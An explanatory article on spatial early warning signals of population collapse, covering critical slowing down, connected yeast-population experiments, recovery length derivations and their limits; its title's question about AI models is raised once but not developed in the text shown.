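# Spatial warning signals and recovery length in connected laboratory populations, and whether comparing many AI models could replace a time series

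## Why a population near collapse recovers slowly

A population under growing pressure may hold up for a long time, collapse quickly, and then stay small even after conditions improve. The sardine stocks off California and Japan in the late 1940s and the Canadian cod fishery in the 1990s are likely examples. Ecologists call the point at which the healthy state disappears a tipping point. Since the 2000s, they have looked for early warning signals, which are measurable changes that come before the collapse and that an observer can detect without a detailed model of the population.

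Most of these signals rest on critical slowing down, in which a population takes longer to recover from a small disturbance as it nears a tipping point. Detecting this usually requires watching one population for a long time. In 2013 Lei Dai, Kirill Korolev and Jeff Gore of MIT used rows of linked yeast cultures to show that the slowing can also be detected in space, by comparing many populations at one moment. If a snapshot of many units can replace a long record of one, the same might hold for other things that exist in many versions, such as AI models. Whether it does depends on why a population recovers slowly, which is easy to see in yeast because the cause of its collapse is simple.

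### Shared sugar and a minimum size

Budding yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*) can live on sucrose, or table sugar, but must first break it into glucose and fructose. It does this with invertase, an enzyme that sits just outside the cell membrane. The cell keeps only about 1 percent of the glucose and fructose it produces, and the rest diffuses away to other cells (Sanchez and Gore, 2013, *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*). In a dense culture this loss hardly matters, because cells live on the sugar that diffuses from their neighbours. In a sparse culture the sugar drifts off into the liquid, and the cells grow slowly on the little they retain. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* (2011) reports that laboratory yeast could not grow from a single cell at low sucrose concentrations.

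Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, measured how growth per cell changes with population density. Growth was about 40 percent faster at intermediate densities than at low ones, and it fell again at high densities because the cells compete for the remaining resources. Ecologists call a per-cell growth rate that rises with density an Allee effect. The effect is strong if small populations shrink.

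Yeast on sucrose grows slowly when sparse, but it does grow. To make small populations shrink, the experimenters added a death rate by moving only a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium every day. At a dilution factor of 750, one cell in 750 goes on to the next day, so the population has to multiply 750-fold in a day to stay level.

Suppose, using round numbers not taken from the experiment, that cells in a sparse culture double 8 times a day, which is 256-fold growth. Cells in a denser culture, growing 40 percent faster, double 11.2 times, which is about 2,350-fold growth. At a daily dilution factor of 750, the sparse culture shrinks every day and dies out, while the denser one grows until crowding slows it down. At a factor of 200 both survive, and at 3,000 both die out.

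The real cultures behaved this way. At a dilution factor of 250, they always reached a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, cultures that started above a critical density settled at a stable one, and those that started below it went extinct. Some replicates (cultures under the same rules and conditions, differing only by chance) that started close to the critical density survived and others went extinct. At higher dilution factors, every population collapsed.

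### The fold bifurcation

The critical density is an unstable equilibrium: daily growth exactly balances daily dilution, but any small deviation grows. The surviving cultures sit at a second, stable equilibrium, where deviations shrink. Dai and colleagues mapped both by running the experiment at eight dilution factors. As the factor increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met and vanished, which mathematicians call a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Beyond it, extinction is the only stable state left. Lowering the dilution factor slightly does not rescue a population that has already collapsed, because its density is now below the critical one.

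Close to the meeting point, every fold looks alike after a suitable change of units. One equation covers them:

dz/dt = r − z²

Here z is the population's state, measured from the density at which the two equilibria meet, and r is the distance to the tipping point. In the yeast cultures, r shrinks as the dilution factor rises. When r is positive, there are two equilibria, a stable one at z = √r and an unstable one at z = −√r. They merge at r = 0, and there are none when r is negative. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses a rescaled version of this equation, with noise added, for a system of ocean currents.

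The slowness follows in two lines. Let x be a small deviation from the stable equilibrium, so that z = √r + x. Put this into the equation:

dx/dt = r − (√r + x)² = −2√r·x − x²

For small x the last term is negligible, leaving dx/dt = −λx, with λ = 2√r. The deviation decays exponentially at the return rate λ, which falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the tipping point. The recovery time, 1/λ, is the time a disturbed population takes to lose about 63 percent of its deviation from equilibrium.

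The warning comes late because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. A population three quarters of the way there still recovers at half its original rate, and one 99 percent of the way there recovers at a tenth of it. Slow recovery is therefore a good sign that the tipping point is near, but a poor early sign that a population has started to approach it.

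In this equation, the return rate and the gap between the stable and unstable equilibria are both 2√r. That gap is the largest drop the population can survive, so a population that recovers slowly is also more fragile. Dai and colleagues tested this fragility directly by adding salt to the cultures for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher factors went extinct. In his doctoral thesis, *Spatio-temporal dynamics before population collapse*, Dai (2014) found that the link between slow recovery and fragility can fail when several features of the environment change at the same time.

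### How slowness shows in the fluctuations

Nobody has to disturb a population deliberately to see it recover. Chance disturbs it all the time, and the traces pile up differently in a fast system and a slow one. With one measurement a day, the simplest description is

x(t+1) = Λx(t) + noise

where x(t) is the deviation from equilibrium on day t and Λ is the return factor, the share of a small deviation that is left after one day. It is the return rate in another form: Λ = e^(−λ), with λ counted per day. Far from the tipping point Λ is well below 1, and at the tipping point it reaches 1. The noise is a fresh random push each day, with mean zero and variance s².

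Two statistics now follow. The variance V measures the typical squared size of the deviations. Today's noise is independent of yesterday's deviation, so the variances of the two terms on the right simply add. If conditions hold steady, V is the same on both days, which gives V = Λ²V + s², and so

V = s²/(1 − Λ²)

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between the density on one day and the density on the next. The covariance of x(t+1) with x(t) is ΛV, where Λ is the return factor and V is the variance, because the noise contributes nothing to it. Dividing by V leaves Λ, so we can estimate the return factor from the correlation between successive days without deliberately disturbing the population.

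| | Λ = 0.5 | Λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation left after three days | 12.5% | 73% |
| Recovery time | 1.4 days | 9.5 days |
| Variance | 1.33 s² | 5.26 s² |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The daily pushes are equally strong in both columns, but the variance is about four times as large in the right column because the effects of old pushes remain when new ones arrive. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about twice as large.

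Dai and colleagues saw changes of about this size in their 2012 cultures. They let the populations settle, then followed at least 46 replicates at each dilution factor for five days. As the populations neared the tipping point, the standard deviation of density more than doubled. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold, partly because the mean fell. The autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the recovery time, rose from under two days to over a week, equivalent to the return factor rising from below about 0.6 to above about 0.87. The fluctuations began to grow substantially around a dilution factor of 1,000, and the autocorrelation time rose markedly only beyond 1,200, which fits the late onset expected from the square root.

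Variance is a less reliable sign of slow recovery than autocorrelation because it depends on the strength of the noise as well as the return rate, whereas autocorrelation depends only on the return rate (Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves, 2023, *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*). A period of rougher weather therefore raises the variance of even a healthy population. But the argument above for autocorrelation assumes that each day's noise is independent of the previous day's. If a cold spell lasts a week, its effect on density also persists, which looks like slow recovery.

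Even real slowing down does not prove that a collapse is coming. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) points out that the same signals can precede harmless, gradual transitions. A collapse can also happen without these signals if one large shock pushes the population below the critical density, or if conditions change faster than the population can follow. The yeast result is convincing largely because the experimenters had located the fold independently of the warning signals.

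### Why a long record is expensive

All this assumes that someone can estimate Λ or V well enough to notice a change. According to a formula from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, the random error in an autocorrelation estimated from n readings has a standard deviation of about √((1 − Λ²)/n). For 50 daily readings at Λ = 0.5, that is 0.12, so a true rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would be indistinguishable from random error.

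Variance is even harder to estimate near the tipping point. When recovery is slow, successive readings largely repeat one another, so the useful amount of data is the number of recovery times that fit into the record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's approximation puts the squared relative error of the variance at 2/(λT), where T is the length of the record. Reducing the relative error to 20 percent takes about 475 days at Λ = 0.9, compared with about 80 days at Λ = 0.5 using the full formula. Measuring every hour instead of every day barely helps, since T stays the same.

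Variance and autocorrelation describe a population at one fixed distance from its tipping point, so analysts compute them in a window that slides along the record. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) cautions that the mean, variance and autocorrelation should stay roughly constant within each window. But a population that needs a warning is one whose conditions are getting worse, so a long window mixes healthy and endangered periods, while a short one covers too few recovery times for a reliable estimate. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model of the Atlantic currents, at the point when a 50-year window can first detect the rise in variance, detecting the rise in autocorrelation takes a window of about 75 years. Direct continuous monitoring of those currents began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had to use 150 years of sea surface temperatures instead.

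Warning signals in a honeybee colony can take longer to detect than the colony takes to collapse. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) simulates a colony approaching collapse. All the indicators could reach statistical significance in an idealised run of up to 10,000 days (more than 27 years), but the paper concludes that detection requires longer and more densely sampled records than practical monitoring usually provides. Mites and the virus associated with them can destroy a colony within one or two years. The model's tipping point is not a fold (the healthy equilibrium falls to zero and loses its stability there), so its time spans do not carry over to yeast, but the mismatch between detection time and collapse time is the same kind of problem. In temperature records from real hives, the expected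 trends appeared but did not reliably distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived.

The 2012 yeast experiment lasted five days, which is very short compared with these numbers. Five days of readings from a single culture with a recovery time of a week would have been useless. The experimenters could use readings from 46 or more replicates in place of a longer time series because every replicate had the same medium and the same dilution factor. A fishery manager has no such replicates, but may have a stretch of coast with many connected local populations. Dai and colleagues ended their 2012 paper by suggesting that indicators based on spatial structure could complement those based on time.

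### Four ways to see the same slowness

The 2013 paper sorted the available signals by whether the population is responding to a single disturbance or to continual random noise, and by whether the observer follows the response over time or across space.

| | Observed in time | Observed in space |
|---|---|---|
| Single disturbance | Recovery time | Recovery length |
| Random noise | Variance and lag-1 autocorrelation over time | Variance across patches and correlation between neighbours |

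Dai, Korolev and Gore proposed recovery length as a warning signal, defined as the distance from a lasting local disturbance over which connected populations return to their normal density. Migration between a disturbed population and its neighbours lowers the neighbours' density. If the neighbours recover quickly, they make up the loss within a short distance. Near the tipping point they recover more slowly and pass more of the loss on to the populations beyond them, so the area of reduced density widens.

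## The experiment on connected yeast populations

The replicate cultures of 2012 were isolated from one another. Neighbouring populations on a coast or in a forest exchange members, which changes what an observer sees, because migrants leave crowded patches and enter those that have lost density. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013), in *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, added migration to the yeast experiment. They first tested whether the warning signals seen in isolated cultures persist when populations are linked, then tested a new signal that depends on the links.

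### One day on the plate

Each patch was one well of a laboratory plate. Every day the cells grew, a fixed fraction of each culture then moved to the neighbouring wells, and the experimenters diluted every culture as they had in 2012. The fraction that moves is the dispersal rate, D. Dai and colleagues set it to 0.5, so half the cells stayed in place and a quarter went to each side. If n(i) is the density of patch i after growth, its density after dispersal is

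(1 − D)·n(i) + (D/2)·[n(i−1) + n(i+1)]

Suppose every patch in a row is at 100 except one, which has dropped to 60. After dispersal, that patch has 30 + 25 + 25 = 80, and each of its two neighbours has 50 + 25 + 15 = 90. The total shortage is still 40, but it is now spread over three patches. Because dispersal only moves cells between patches, the row can make up the loss only by growing.

If all patches have the same density, the formula returns that density unchanged. Symmetric dispersal therefore doesn't change the equilibrium of a uniform row or its tipping point. Connected and isolated populations are thus equally far from collapse at a given dilution factor, so any difference in their warning signals must come from migration.

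The plate held 20 isolated populations and four rows of ten connected patches. Dai and colleagues grew both groups at dilution factors from 500 to 1,600. At 1,700, most populations collapsed, which fits the fold bifurcation they had mapped in 2012.

### Measuring the fluctuations

Each day, the experimenters calculated the coefficient of variation across the patches of a row. This spatial measure needs only one day's densities. It can replace variation over time only if sampling many patches on one day is equivalent to sampling one patch on many days, which is easier to arrange on a laboratory plate than on a coast. It also leaves out fluctuations shared by the whole row, because they change the mean but not the differences between patches.

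The lag-1 autocorrelation still needs a record in time, though a short one will do if many patches contribute to it.

Density differed systematically across the plate, which can distort both statistics, so Dai and colleagues removed this gradient before they analysed the fluctuations. For example, density might rise evenly along a row of ten patches, from 10 percent below the mean to 10 percent above it, with no random fluctuation. The coefficient of variation would already be 6.7 percent. Moran's I, a standard measure of how alike neighbouring patches are, would be 0.78, close to the value for near-perfect likeness. An observer who took these figures at face value would see strong warning signals in a perfectly steady row. The gradient would also distort the autocorrelation, because a patch that is always 10 percent too dense looks like one that never recovers.

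In a short row, removing a gradient may also remove some of the real signal, because a slow deviation that stretches over many patches can look much like a gradient. Estimating the gradient from many days of data reduces this risk, because a fixed gradient is then easier to distinguish from a temporary deviation.

### Weaker signals in the connected rows

The coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation both rose as the dilution factor approached the tipping point, but they rose less in the connected populations than in the isolated ones. The autocorrelation in the connected populations reached only about 0.6.

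For an isolated culture, a return factor of 0.6 means a recovery time of about two days, close to that of the 2012 cultures when they were far from the tipping point. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, a manager who judged connected populations by the standard for isolated ones could mistake a population close to collapse for a healthy one. The rise is detectable, but only by comparing connected populations with each other.

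Dai and colleagues suggest that dispersal may weaken the signals by evening out local differences. They supported this explanation with an autoregressive model, which extends the previous section's day-to-day equation to linked patches. In that model, the random pushes are equally strong at every density, which may not be true of real populations.

A further treatment supports this explanation. The experimenters mixed the populations completely every day, so all patches started the next day alike. This is the most extreme case of dispersal, and it almost eliminated the rise in variation between patches, even though the populations were approaching the same tipping point. A snapshot with little variation between patches can therefore be misleading about how close a tipping point is.

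### No measurable rise in spatial correlation

Theory predicts that neighbouring patches become more alike near a tipping point, because a disturbance in one lasts long enough to spread to the next. Spatial correlation did not rise measurably in the yeast. Dai and colleagues concluded from simulations of their system that the experiment had too few data to detect the increase.

The size of the plate makes this plausible. A row of ten patches has nine pairs of neighbours, so four rows provide 36 pairs a day. If the pairs are independent and the true correlation is near zero, the estimate has a random error of about 1/√36, or 0.17, so a true rise of 0.2 would be hard to detect on any one day. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 400 independent pairs, or about 44 rows of ten patches. Measuring the same plate on more days also helps, but less as the tipping point nears.

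A simulation that explains why an effect would be invisible is weaker evidence for the effect than observing it. The experiment is compatible with either no rise in spatial correlation or a rise too small to see. The group had met a similar problem a year earlier. In 2012 Dai and colleagues tested skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are and which some theorists had proposed as a warning signal. They found no systematic change, and their simulations indicated that none would be detectable with their sample size. In the model, the magnitude of skewness also fell as the dilution factor increased, contrary to the earlier theoretical argument. They concluded that skewness was a poor signal in yeast. They attributed the spatial correlation result to the amount of data, so an experiment with a larger plate could still settle whether correlation rises.

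Another laboratory experiment did find a rise. *Network resilience* (2020) describes work on the water flea *Daphnia magna* in which experimenters steadily worsened the animals' conditions. Spatial correlation, the coefficient of variation, autocorrelation and skewness all gave evidence of the approaching transition as early as 110 days, or eight generations, beforehand. The result shows that laboratory populations can produce the signal, but it is weaker evidence about collapses like the yeast's. Dai and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that the water fleas probably went through a transcritical bifurcation, in which the population declines smoothly to zero without a sudden drop, and that the experimenters had not located the tipping point directly.

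### One bad patch at the end of a row

The first experiment relied on chance disturbances, but in the second the experimenters imposed a lasting one by placing a bad patch, with a dilution factor of 2,500, beside five better ones. The five better patches shared the same dilution factor within each run, and it ranged from 500 to 1,400 between runs.

A population cannot persist alone at a dilution factor of 2,500, since the tipping point lies well below that. Migrants from the neighbouring patch keep some cells in the bad patch. The neighbour sends a quarter of its cells there each day and gets few in return. If the neighbour and the next patch along stand at 100 after growth and the bad patch at 10, dispersal at D = 0.5 brings the neighbour down to 50 + 25 + 2.5 = 77.5. It returns to 100 by the following evening only if it recovers strongly enough.

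After some days, density along the row settles into a steady profile, low beside the bad patch and rising with distance. Density never quite reaches its equilibrium, so measuring the recovery length requires a rule for where to stop, and Dai and colleagues used two such rules.

The half-point estimator is the distance from the bad patch at which density reaches half its equilibrium value, with interpolation between patches. The exponential estimator fits a curve to the profile,

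n(x) = n* · (1 − a·e^(−x/L))

where x is the distance in patches, n* the equilibrium density, and a the share of the density missing at the bad patch. L is the recovery length: over each stretch of L patches, the remaining shortfall shrinks by about 63 percent, just as it does over one recovery time.

The following two profiles are invented to show how the estimators work. Densities are percentages of the equilibrium value.

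| Distance from the bad patch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Half-point | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 20 | 84 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 patches | 0.6 patches |
| Slow recovery | 5 | 34 | 53 | 67 | 77 | 84 | 1.8 patches | 2.8 patches |

The half-point is simple to read off and assumes no particular shape for the curve, but it also depends on how empty the bad patch is. Lowering the bad patch in the table's quick profile from 20 to 5 percent, with L unchanged, moves the half-point outward from 0.47 to 0.59 patches. The exponential estimator separates the depth of the disturbance from the distance over which it fades, but it requires a good value for the equilibrium density and enough patches to show the shape of the curve. In the slow profile, the fifth patch has reached only 84 percent of the equilibrium, so an observer who took it as the normal state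 would underestimate L.

### How far recovery length rose

As the dilution factor of the better patches increased towards the tipping point, the half-point recovery length rose roughly fourfold, from under 0.5 to about 2 patches, and the exponential recovery length rose more than threefold. Because the two estimators have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone. If the bad patch had only become emptier, the half-point could have moved a little, but the exponential length would not have tripled.

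The low end of the half-point range, half a patch, is less certain because it is shorter than the spacing between measurements. The value comes from interpolation and shows little more than that recovery was almost complete in the first better patch. The high end is more reliable, since a half-point of 2 means that two whole patches were at or below about half their normal density. At that stage the populations were still alive, at a dilution factor that uniform rows also survived.

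In these runs each row had constant conditions and time to settle, which a threatened population does not have. Dai and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which conditions worsened while the populations were growing and dispersing. This is a harder test because a density profile takes time to form. If stress increases faster than the loss can spread from patch to patch, the profile reflects the milder conditions of a few days earlier, and the measured recovery length is too short. This lag gets worse near the tipping point because recovery is slow there. Dai and colleagues report that recovery length increased substantially before the populations collapsed.

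Dai and his colleagues concluded that the spatial scale of recovery could provide a "superior" warning signal in spatially extended systems. They were comparing it with the coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation, which rose less when migration linked the populations, whereas recovery length exists only in linked populations. In his thesis a year later, Dai called recovery length simply a warning signal. That claim is easier to defend, because a signal's usefulness depends on how large its rise is compared with its random error, and on how much measurement is needed. A fourfold rise in a statistic that varies widely from one snapshot to the next may be less useful than a twofold rise in a steady one. The two sets of rows also had different layouts, one uniform and the other with a bad patch at the end, so no single row provided all the signals for a direct comparison.

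### Limits of the design

Sample size is one limit, as the null result on spatial correlation shows. Another is that the recovery-length experiment had only five better patches in a row. A recovery length of about 2 fits within five patches, but one of 5 or 10 would not, so the row would be too short to measure the recovery length when the danger was greatest.

Unlike most field ecologists, the experimenters also knew where the bad patch began and how bad it was, and they had chosen the dispersal rate. The better patches shared the same medium and the same dilution factor. According to MIT News' *Early warning signs of population collapse*, a field measurement would require population densities in a series of adjacent areas at increasing distances from a boundary between good and bad habitat. Dai argued there that such data are easier to get than long records, since satellite images or a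 single survey can supply them. That is a fair point, but the surveyed areas may differ in ways that the better yeast patches did not. If the soil improves with distance from the boundary, density will rise with distance too, and an observer may mistake the effect of the soil for slow recovery.

*Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* simulated disturbances of random size at random places in a harvested landscape where growth conditions varied. Average recovery rates still clearly fell as harvesting brought the landscape closer to collapse. But individual recoveries varied a good deal, depending on the location and size of the disturbance and how many neighbours the damaged patch had. Information on any of these could reduce the scatter. The simulations measured recovery rates over time, so they do not test recovery length. They suggest, though, that a single boundary could mislead where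 growth conditions vary, and that an average over several would be safer.

In 2013 the MIT researchers hoped to extend the work to natural populations such as honeybees, fisheries and forests. Yeast produces about ten generations a day, so an experiment of a few weeks covers more generations than most records of fish or deer. This speed made the test possible. It also let the yeast settle into a clear spatial profile within days, whereas a slowly breeding species may need decades to do so after its habitat changes.

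### Later work on linked yeast

Five years later, Gore's laboratory linked yeast populations in a different pattern, the star network (Limdi, Pérez-Escudero and colleagues, 2018, *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation*). In each network, one central patch exchanged cells with nine side patches that had no direct links to one another. Every patch sent out 60 percent of its cells each day. The side patches sent all their migrants to the centre, and the centre divided its migrants among the nine side patches.

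This rule makes migration lopsided. If all ten patches start at the same density, a side patch keeps 40 percent of its cells in the first round and gains about 7 percent from the centre, so it ends with about 47 percent of its original number. The centre ends with 5.8 times its original number. For a side patch, a nominal dilution factor of 650 therefore acts on that first day like a factor of almost 1,400. Migration brings the tipping point closer in a star, but doesn't shift it in a row with even dispersal and uniform conditions.

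The experiment confirmed this. At a dilution factor of 1,300, all four sets of isolated populations survived and all three star networks died out. In the model that Limdi and colleagues fitted to their data, the side patches collapse first. The centre then keeps sending out migrants but receives none, and soon collapses too.

A one-day salt shock gave the opposite result. At a dilution factor of 750, all three star networks recovered, while four of the five sets of isolated populations went extinct. The dense central patch survived the shock and reseeded its neighbours. Most of these experiments mixed yeast that makes invertase with a strain that only uses the sugar others release. Cultures of invertase producers alone, which are closer to the yeast used in 2012 and 2013, showed the same trends.

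These results make any warning signal in a network harder to interpret. In the equation for a single population near a fold, slow recovery, closeness to the tipping point and fragility all go together, but in the star they do not. At the same dilution factor, the star is closer to its tipping point than isolated populations are, yet it withstands a larger temporary shock. The model predicts an exception very close to the tipping point. An observer should look at a network's weakest patches to judge whether it can bear steadily worsening conditions, and at its strongest patches to judge whether it can survive a temporary shock.

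Limdi and colleagues measured cell density, the fraction of invertase producers, and survival under steady stress and after the salt shock. They report no test of variance, autocorrelation, spatial correlation or recovery length, so their results don't show whether any of these would have given warning before the side patches failed.

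## Recovery length: definition, derivation and limits

The recovery length of a population depends on how quickly the population recovers in one place and how far its members move in the meantime. Slower recovery and faster movement both make it longer, and much of the difficulty in interpreting a recovery length comes from the movement.

### Continuous space

Imagine a long, uniform coast with a bad stretch at one end that keeps density low. Let u be the shortfall at distance x from the bad stretch, meaning how far density lies below its equilibrium. Local growth removes a small shortfall at the return rate λ. Random movement evens out differences between neighbouring places, as diffusion does, and the diffusion coefficient κ measures how fast. Together they give

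∂u/∂t = −λu + κ·∂²u/∂x²

Once the profile has settled, the left side is zero, which leaves d²u/dx² = (λ/κ)·u. The solution that fades with distance is

u(x) = u(0)·e^(−x/L), with L = √(κ/λ)

This L is the recovery length that the exponential estimator measured in the yeast. It is roughly how far individuals wander during one recovery time.

Near a fold, λ = 2√r, where r is the distance to the tipping point. Recovery time, 1/λ, therefore grows as r^(−1/2), while recovery length, L, grows only as r^(−1/4) and so responds even later. Halfway to the tipping point, L is 19 percent longer than at the start. Fifteen sixteenths of the way there, recovery time has quadrupled and L has doubled. For L to quadruple, r must fall to 1/256 of its original value.

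### A row of patches

The yeast cells moved between separate wells once a day, so a daily rule replaces the diffusion equation. Let u(i) be the shortfall in patch i after a day's growth. Dispersal mixes it with the neighbours' shortfalls, and the next round of dilution and growth leaves a share Λ, the return factor:

next day's u(i) = Λ·{(1 − D)·u(i) + (D/2)·[u(i−1) + u(i+1)]}

In a settled profile, tomorrow's shortfall equals today's. If the shortfall fades exponentially, the neighbour nearer the bad patch has e^(1/L) times the shortfall of patch i, and the farther one has e^(−1/L) times as much. Half the sum of those two factors is the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(1/L). Dividing both sides by u(i) gives

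1 = Λ·[1 − D + D·cosh(1/L)]

and so

cosh(1/L) = 1 + (1 − Λ)/(ΛD)

The following values are an illustration for a dispersal rate of D = 0.5, not a fit to the experiment.

| Return factor Λ | Recovery time | Shortfall left one patch further on | Recovery length L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 17% | 0.57 patches |
| 0.8 | 4.5 days | 38% | 1.04 patches |
| 0.9 | 9.5 days | 52% | 1.53 patches |

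A hand calculation shows how the profile stays in place. At Λ = 0.9, suppose three successive patches fall short by 20, 10.4 and 5.4. After dispersal, the middle patch falls short by 5.2 + 5 + 1.35 = 11.55. Growth leaves 90 percent of that, which is 10.4 again.

From the top row of the table to the bottom, recovery time rises 6.6-fold and recovery length 2.7-fold. With κ = D/2, the continuous formula gives almost the same lengths (0.60, 1.06 and 1.54), so the spacing of the patches matters little here unless recovery is very quick.

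### Why the slower signal can be clearer

A smaller random error can make up for the slower growth of recovery length. Recovery length is calculated from an average density profile, where better data reduce the effect of chance fluctuations, whereas variance and autocorrelation are calculated from the fluctuations themselves.

Suppose the first two patches beside a bad one fall short of normal density by 40 and 20 percent. The shortfall halves over one patch, so L is 1/ln 2, or 1.44 patches. If chance shifts each density independently by about 2 percentage points, the estimate of L has a random error of about 16 percent. With fluctuations half as large, the error is about 8 percent. An estimate of the standard deviation across ten independent patches has a random error of about 24 percent, however small the fluctuations are. An experimenter can also make the profile clearer by deepening the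 disturbance, but has no similar way to make the variance of a quiet population easier to measure.

This advantage shrinks close to the tipping point, where fluctuations are larger and repeated snapshots of one row add less. Averaging over several separate rows helps more.

A single snapshot gives the recovery length L but not the return rate λ = κ/L², because κ depends on how far individuals move. An observer who does not know κ cannot tell whether a recovery length of 3 kilometres indicates a healthy population. The observer also needs a length measured at an earlier date, or in another place where individuals move in the same way, for comparison.

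### Correlation length and edge influence

Correlation length is the distance over which random deviations in density stay similar. In the simplest continuous row, with independent noise at every point, it equals the recovery length, because growth and movement act on random and imposed deviations in the same way. Observers estimate the two lengths differently, and the estimates are open to different errors. A heatwave along the whole coast makes distant populations fluctuate together, which increases the measured correlation length even if recovery has not slowed. It does not change the average density profile beside a bad stretch, which is used to estimate recovery length, as long as growth and movement stay the same. In the yeast populations, recovery length rose measurably but correlation length did not.

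Forest ecologists use another distance, edge influence, which is how far into a forest a nearby clearing makes the conditions or vegetation differ from the interior. Wind, heat and sunlight from the clearing can alter the forest for a long way even if its trees recover quickly. Recovery length covers only the loss that spreads inward through the population's movement. Both effects occur near a real clearing, and a survey of tree density alone cannot separate them.

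### Recovery after a single local loss

Unlike a lasting disturbance, a fire or storm removes part of a population once, so an observer can time the recovery of the damaged spot. van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator for Loss of Ecosystem Resilience*, asked whether this local recovery time reveals how close a whole landscape is to collapse. They simulated vegetation under harvesting, both on a continuous square 100 metres across and on a network of 100 patches. In each run they removed all biomass from 1 or 5 percent of the area and timed its return at the centre.

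Recovery slowed smoothly as harvesting increased, much as it does after a small disturbance to an entire population, but the cause is partly different. Critical slowing down concerns small deviations from equilibrium, and a cleared area is far from equilibrium. It would stay near the low-biomass state if plants did not spread in from outside. Its recovery time therefore depends on dispersal and the size of the clearing as well as on local growth.

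van de Leemput and colleagues also found that the area affected by the clearing grew steadily as the landscape approached collapse. They noted its similarity to recovery length, but they studied it only briefly. Applying L = √(κ/λ) to their equations gives an idea of the scale. With the lower of their two dispersal rates, L is 2.3 metres at a harvest rate of 2 and 4.3 metres at 2.55, close to the fold at about 2.60. The recovery time for small disturbances rises from 2.1 to 7.3 days over the same range.

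It is feasible to clear one small area of a lake's vegetation and time its return, but not to remove 10 percent of the vegetation throughout the lake. But clearing an area may change more than vegetation density. The paper reports that open spaces in seagrass meadows attract swans, which delay or prevent regrowth. An observer unaware of the swans would think the whole meadow was in worse condition than it is.

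### A bad patch that starts the collapse

The formula for L assumes that the healthy population beside the bad area does not retreat, but it may. Where a healthy region borders an empty one, the healthy region expands into the empty one under mild harvesting but shrinks under heavier harvesting. In a continuous landscape, the border stands still at a harvest rate called the Maxwell point, which is lower than the rate at the fold.

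In the equations of van de Leemput and colleagues, the Maxwell point is at a harvest rate of about 2.35, well short of 2.60. Between these rates, an undisturbed landscape would survive, but a large enough bad area would spread until the whole landscape collapsed. At the Maxwell point, L is only about 2.9 metres, a quarter longer than at a harvest rate of 2. A manager who waited for L to double would have no warning of a collapse that spread from a large bad area.

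In simulations of the continuous landscape with low dispersal, clearing just 1 percent of the area could make the whole system collapse before the fold. Larger clearings did so at lower harvest rates. After some clearings, total biomass fell further before recovering, so the early part of a recovery can look like the start of a collapse. In the network, the cleared patch could also stay empty indefinitely while its neighbours stayed healthy. This happened over a wider range of harvest rates when dispersal was low.

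In these simulations, the recovery rate fell as the harvest rate approached the level at which that particular clearing would spread or stay empty. The recovery rate therefore measured the landscape's capacity to recover from a loss of that size, not its distance to the fold.

Adding movement to the fold equation, dz/dt = r − z², gives an exact limit for a lasting disturbance in a continuous row close to the fold. A settled profile exists only while the shortfall at the boundary is at most 3√r. A uniform population survives a shortfall of up to 2√r, so movement from farther along the row allows a drop 50% larger. Beyond the limit, the low density spreads along the row.

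As the shortfall approaches 3√r, the profile also changes shape. When the shortfall is small, it halves within a distance of 0.69 L. At the limit, the profile flattens next to the boundary, and that distance is 1.76 L. A half-point measure can therefore rise two and a half times as much as L. The flattening may partly explain why the half-point length in the yeast rose roughly fourfold, although its effect is hard to separate from that of interpolating between so few patches. Because of the flattening, the half-point may also respond to an approaching spread when the exponential tail of the profile hardly changes.

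### Rows that are too short

If no individuals can leave the far end of a short row, the shortfall levels off there. When L equals the length of the row, the shortfall at the far end is still about 65 percent of the shortfall at the near end.

If an observer treats the density at the far end as normal, half of the apparent shortfall always disappears within the first 29 percent of the row, however slow the recovery. In a row of five patches, the half-point could therefore never exceed about 1.5 patches. Taking the normal density from an independent source, such as a row without a bad patch, avoids this error.

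Time limits the measurement of long recovery lengths, as does the number of patches. At D = 0.5, a recovery length of 5 patches corresponds to a return factor of 0.99 and a recovery time of about 100 days, so even a much longer row would need months of constant conditions before its profile settled.

Zelnik, Arnoldi and Loreau (2019), in *The three regimes of spatial recovery*, describe the same limit in general terms. They compare the size of a landscape with a length equal to the square root of the ratio of its diffusion coefficient to its local growth rate. The transition zone between a disturbed and a healthy region is typically about 10 times this length. In a landscape smaller than its transition zone, a disturbance spreads everywhere before recovery gets under way, and recovery length can no longer be measured. They call this the mixing regime. Slower local recovery pushes a population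 towards it. However, a flat profile doesn't prove that a population is in danger, because a small, healthy population with very mobile members can also be in this regime.

### Movement that changes with stress

In the yeast experiment, dispersal (D) was fixed, so any change in recovery length (L) came from recovery. In most natural populations, D may vary. Hungry animals may travel farther, which lengthens L even if recovery stays the same. Weakened animals may move less, which hides a slowdown in recovery.

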